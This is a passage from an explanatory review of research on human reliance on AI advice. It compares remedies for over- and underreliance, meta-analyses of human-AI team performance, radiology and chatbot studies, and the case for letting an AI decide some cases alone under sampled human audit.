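Paying for accuracy itself is simpler. It made people consult the AI less often in the film experiments, but it gives them no particular reason to pretend they worked alone.

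### Six designs for choosing a meal

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs for helping people choose meals suitable for someone with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions three times, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with one of the six designs added. Two designs explained the answer in words or pictures, and two showed the AI's confidence or a chart of its past performance beside the person's own. The other two required more work from participants, who either entered their own confidence and guessed the AI's, or considered questions the AI asked about its suggestion.

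Overreliance and underreliance were both common across the six groups as a whole. When the AI was wrong, people gave up 94 of 203 right first answers and kept about 54% (the relative self-reliance, or RSR). When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of 481 wrong first answers, or about 42% (the relative AI reliance, or RAIR).

Showing the AI's confidence is the only design that the paper consistently describes as helpful. It improved people's accuracy and a measure of how much more often they followed right advice than wrong advice. The paper contradicts itself about several other designs. It reports in one passage that the AI's questions improved people's reliance and in another that they worsened it, and it gives conflicting accounts of whether pictures improved accuracy.

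The comparison also put the two designs that asked for more thought at a disadvantage, because people saw them only after answering the same question twice. One participant said they had already made up their mind by then. With 18 people for each design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It offers no good evidence that making people reflect after they see the advice improves their choices, and people found those two designs less useful than written explanations.

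### Warnings and lessons

A warning is easier to add than a new procedure, but people have to notice it and understand what to do. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that participants still rated AI-written information as generally credible when it carried a disclaimer. Some had apparently stopped noticing disclaimers. Others took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest or knew its limits, which increased their confidence in it. These findings are based on ratings, so they don't show how often people would have followed wrong advice.

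The warnings that Vicente and Matute tested in their tissue-classification experiments changed people's behaviour, including later in the same experiment, when they worked without the AI. Whether the AI missed the disease or reported it where there was none made no significant difference.

These warnings probably worked by making people look more carefully, since they did not tell people which images the AI would get wrong. That was enough because the task was easy. Anyone could find the right answer by comparing the numbers of dark and light cells, and rejecting the AI's label carried little risk. In a harder task, where people who doubt the AI have no better answer of their own, the same warning could lead them to reject as much good advice as bad.

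Teaching people about AI has had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI-literacy lessons improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But according to its title, a 2025 study cited in that paper found that a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had taken a 20-hour course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

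More specific training seems to reduce overreliance better, as it did for Skitka's students. Their training worked because they were taught to check instruments that were reliable. Teaching people in general terms that language models make mistakes gives them a reason to be suspicious, but no way to tell which answers to doubt.

### The remedies compared

The table gives each remedy's effect against the usual design in the same experiment. A fall in underreliance is an improvement.

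| Remedy | Sample | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer first, wait or ask** | 199 online participants | Fell from 64% to 48% | Probably rose slightly; accuracy with right advice went from about 72% to 67% |
| **Implicit answers, disclaimers or highlights** | 400 online participants | Fell | Generally rose; the disclaimer improved the balance on one of two tasks |
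| **Explanations adapted to trust, real language model** | 60 laypeople | Fell from 56.4% to 42.4% at high trust | Fell from 65.1% to 44.4% at low trust |
| **10-second pause at high trust** | Laypeople, about 30 per group | Fell | Any rise was smaller than the fall in overreliance |
| **Flat bonus for independent answers** | 120 people, including the group without a bonus | Acceptance fell from 22.1% to 15.4% where people were better | Acceptance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% where the AI was better, partly through gaming |
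| **Targeted bonus for independent answers** | 120 people, including the group without a bonus | Acceptance fell from 22.1% to 13.1% where people were better | Acceptance fell from 73.4% to 52.3% where the AI was better, partly through gaming |
| **AI's confidence shown for meal choices** | 18 people | Improved on a measure combining both errors | Improved on the same combined measure |
| **Warnings about AI errors** | 616 people in three experiments | Fell | Not established |

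## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

Even if a remedy reduces overreliance, it may not produce complementary team performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

### When overriding the AI pays

When a person has the final say, the result depends on how accurate the AI is and how well the person chooses when to override it:

joint accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases rightly overridden − share wrongly overridden

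In the 100-case example used earlier to compare measures of reliance, the AI was right in 80 cases. The person rightly overrode it in 4 cases and wrongly overrode it in 9, so the final decision was right in 80 + 4 − 9 = 75 cases. That is more than the 60 the person would have got right alone, but fewer than the AI's 80.

To beat the AI, a person must therefore make more right overrides than wrong ones. The two reliance rates, relative self-reliance (RSR) and relative AI reliance (RAIR), give the same condition:

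RSR × share of cases where only the person is right > (1 − RAIR) × share where only the AI is right

The room for gain is the share of cases where only the person is right. It shrinks as the AI improves and when the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Throughout the table, the person is right 60% of the time when working alone and has an RSR of 0.40, as in the example.

| | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Best possible joint accuracy | RAIR needed to beat the AI |
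|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right 80% of the time, as in the example** | 10% | 30% | 90% | Above 87% |
| **AI right 95% of the time, unrelated mistakes** | 3% | 38% | 98% | Above 97% |
| **AI right 80% of the time, mostly shared mistakes** | 2% | 22% | 82% | Above 96% |

These figures leave out the rare cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person then finds the right answer. The person in the example had a RAIR of 70%. To improve on the 95% AI, they would have to accept almost all of its correct advice while still rejecting 40% of its wrong advice.

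### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, which dated from January 2020 to June 2023 and were reported in 74 papers. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To average results from different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

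People with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The size and direction of this second difference varied with the task and with whether the person or the AI was better alone.

| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
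|---|---|
| **All experiments** | −0.23 |
| **Decision tasks** | −0.27 |
| **Creation tasks** | +0.19 |
| **AI better alone** | −0.54 |
| **People better alone** | +0.46 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

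Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, always picking the right side in a disagreement would have given about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Working together could therefore have beaten either alone on both tasks, but it did so only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

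Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Bansal and colleagues' results on beer reviews are consistent with this, because people and the AI together beat either alone whether or not people saw explanations.

The average loss does not predict the result in any particular workplace, because about 98% of the variation between the results came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI is also a harsh test, since an employer may not know in advance which is better. When the two are close, picking the winner after the results are in slightly exaggerates the loss, because it favours whichever was lucky. Where law or safety rules out letting an AI decide alone, the relevant comparison is with people alone, whom the combinations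 usually outperformed.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the results. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (effect size 0.35).

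The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than one in ten came with a test of the AI alone. Most of this research therefore can't show whether the person improved on what the AI would have done alone. The automated method could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

Unlike the 2024 review, the new analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Explanations may have led people to follow a usually accurate AI more often, as they seem to have done in the used-car experiment, rather than helping them catch errors. The larger gains may also reflect other differences between experiments with and without explanations. The analysis found better results, on both comparisons, where the person and the AI had divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these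 links as ideas for future experiments, not as proof of cause.

### Radiologists with extra information

A person should be most useful when they know something the AI doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 radiologists, who judged chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned only from X-rays, so it lacked the information in the history. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

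The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate still. Clinical histories brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' standard. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their estimates on average, although it moved them about 18% closer to the AI's.

The AI's predictions helped radiologists in some cases and hurt them in others, and these effects cancelled out on average. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt those who had been confident, often correctly, that there was no disease. Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

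Agarwal and colleagues infer that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent evidence, although they were based on the same X-rays the radiologists had read. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and their own had a weight of 0.88.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises it to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If the AI's prediction rests on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 75%. Counting the shadow twice would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Even a radiologist who gave the prediction only a quarter of that weight would reach about 80%. But if the prediction rested on new evidence, the same low weight would waste most of the information.

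Double-counting can explain the harm, but giving AI predictions too little weight can't explain it alone, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up no worse off. This explanation is inferred from comparing three models of how people update their beliefs, a comparison the researchers had not preregistered. The finding that AI predictions brought no average gain is firmer and does not depend on the models.

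### Giving each case to one or the other

If people combine their own judgement with an AI's so poorly, an organisation could instead let the AI decide some cases alone and people decide the rest. The result is then:

joint accuracy = right answers on the AI's cases + right answers on the person's cases, divided by all cases

Suppose an AI judges 100 cases. It is right in 58 of the 60 where it is confident and 22 of the 40 where it is not, for a total of 80. A person who is right 60% of the time would get 24 of the 40 uncertain cases right. If the AI decides the confident cases and the person decides the other 40, they would get 58 + 24 = 82 right, more than the AI's 80 or the person's 60 alone.

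This works only if the AI's confidence identifies cases on which people do better than the AI. An overconfident AI would keep cases that it should hand to a person. The law and the organisation's rules must also allow the AI to decide some cases alone.

Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental results to calculate the best way to divide X-rays between radiologists and AI when checking for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. Their rule used the AI's prediction to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. When missing a disease was costly enough, radiologists would read 51% of the X-rays, mostly without seeing the prediction. Compared with having unaided radiologists read every X-ray, the most accurate division would reduce the cost of errors and save $4.90 of the $10 spent on a radiologist's time per patient. These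 results were calculated from data on each way of working, and the research did not test the division itself in a hospital.

The calculation assumes that radiologists would be just as accurate on a selected set of cases as on a mixed one. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this, because systems that learn when to pass cases to people tend to pass on the kinds that were rarest in their training data. Three such systems were set to pass on 10% of chest X-rays overall, but they passed on 38% to 48% of those in a class that made up only 3% of the training images.

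To see how such a selection affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants who saw mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind than participants who saw a more even mix. The researchers suggest that people expect a mixture and begin to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, as students do in multiple-choice exams. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the fall in accuracy. In the example above, if the person's accuracy on the 40 uncertain cases fell from 60% to 50%, the total would drop to 78, and the AI would do better alone.

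### When the AI is usually right

The stronger a model is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered exam questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, both on their own and with a chatbot. The study found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people would be when using it.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,199 of those answers, all from cases where people answered first and the AI then made a definite recommendation. People were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI.

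| | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| **Llama-3.1-8b** | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Human involvement made the stronger model's answers less accurate and made no measurable difference to the weaker model's. Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have, close to the figure for the radiologists. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70% of the time. In a simulation, a rule that weighed people's stated confidence against the model's record on each question followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and was right 87.7% of the time. The rule was more accurate than people were, but no more accurate than GPT-4o alone.

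With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because people could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. Human judgement therefore seems to have helped when the model made more mistakes.

In their mathematical model, adding a person can make decisions worse even when the AI is only a few points more accurate than the person. Suppose someone is right 76% of the time alone, half of the AI's evidence duplicates what they already know, and they treat all of it as new. The AI alone does better than the pair once it is right about 82% of the time. If the person also gives the AI's evidence only half weight, that threshold falls to about 80%. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that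 double-counting does no harm when the person and the AI share no evidence. On the *ChatBench* questions, the estimated overlap was small, so too little trust in the AI probably did more harm than double-counting.

Both chatbots are now old, and these were exam questions with known answers. A stronger model would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct on such questions. Suppose an AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of its right answers, or about 10 cases, the number of correct answers falls to about 984. To improve on the AI alone, the reviewer would have to wrongly override fewer than 4 of the 990.

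### Rare mistakes and tired eyes

The reviewer's 40% may be optimistic, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Pesenti and colleagues describe this prevalence effect in visual searches where no more than 10% of images contain a target. Researchers have found it among trained staff in simulated airport screening and in real breast-cancer screening. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of images contained one. Pooling several people's judgements did not solve the problem, because a majority vote is wrong when most people miss the target.

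These people were searching images, but people checking a coding agent's work have a similar difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, visibly failed a check, or contained a defect that the checks did not catch. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the signs of a problem.

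In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Dissanayake and colleagues point out that this can be a reasonable way to save effort, but it leaves the person with no signal for when to start checking again.

Some of the remaining mistakes are on problems that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and more time to reason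 helped much less there than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

A person could catch these mistakes, since anyone who looked at the mugs could correct the count. But a reviewer has little reason to look when the same model has just solved a difficult problem, and a model that succeeds on one try may fail on the next. The scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

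### Should the AI decide some cases alone?

The case for removing people from some decisions is that they can make the results worse. GPT-4o was more accurate alone than with the *ChatBench* participants. On X-rays where the radiology AI was confident that a disease was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who had its prediction. The radiologists could instead spend that time on other work, including the X-rays it was uncertain about, where they did better than the AI.

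One argument against using a fixed rule based on the AI's confidence is that people often know things the AI doesn't. Clinical histories made the radiologists more accurate, and a fixed rule can't account for facts the AI never received. Average accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. A reviewer who introduces ten harmless errors but prevents one death may be worth having, even though they lower average accuracy.

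An AI's accuracy can also change when the equipment, the patients or the model changes. A system that decides alone may then repeat the same mistake in every similar case before anyone notices. People who have stopped making a decision may be out of practice when they have to take over. In one colonoscopy study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell after they began using it, though the study could not establish the cause. The EU AI Act's oversight duties will also limit how far organisations can remove people from high-risk uses.

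These objections are weaker when the person only approves what the AI has decided. A radiologist who accepts every confident prediction will not notice a new fault in the AI or stay in practice at reading scans. An organisation could instead let the AI decide the cases it handles best, and have people judge a random sample of them without seeing its answers. If the AI is normally wrong in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 would contain about three mistakes, so it would reveal a tenfold rise in errors but not a doubling. Someone would still have to work out, for each disagreement, whether the AI or the person was wrong.
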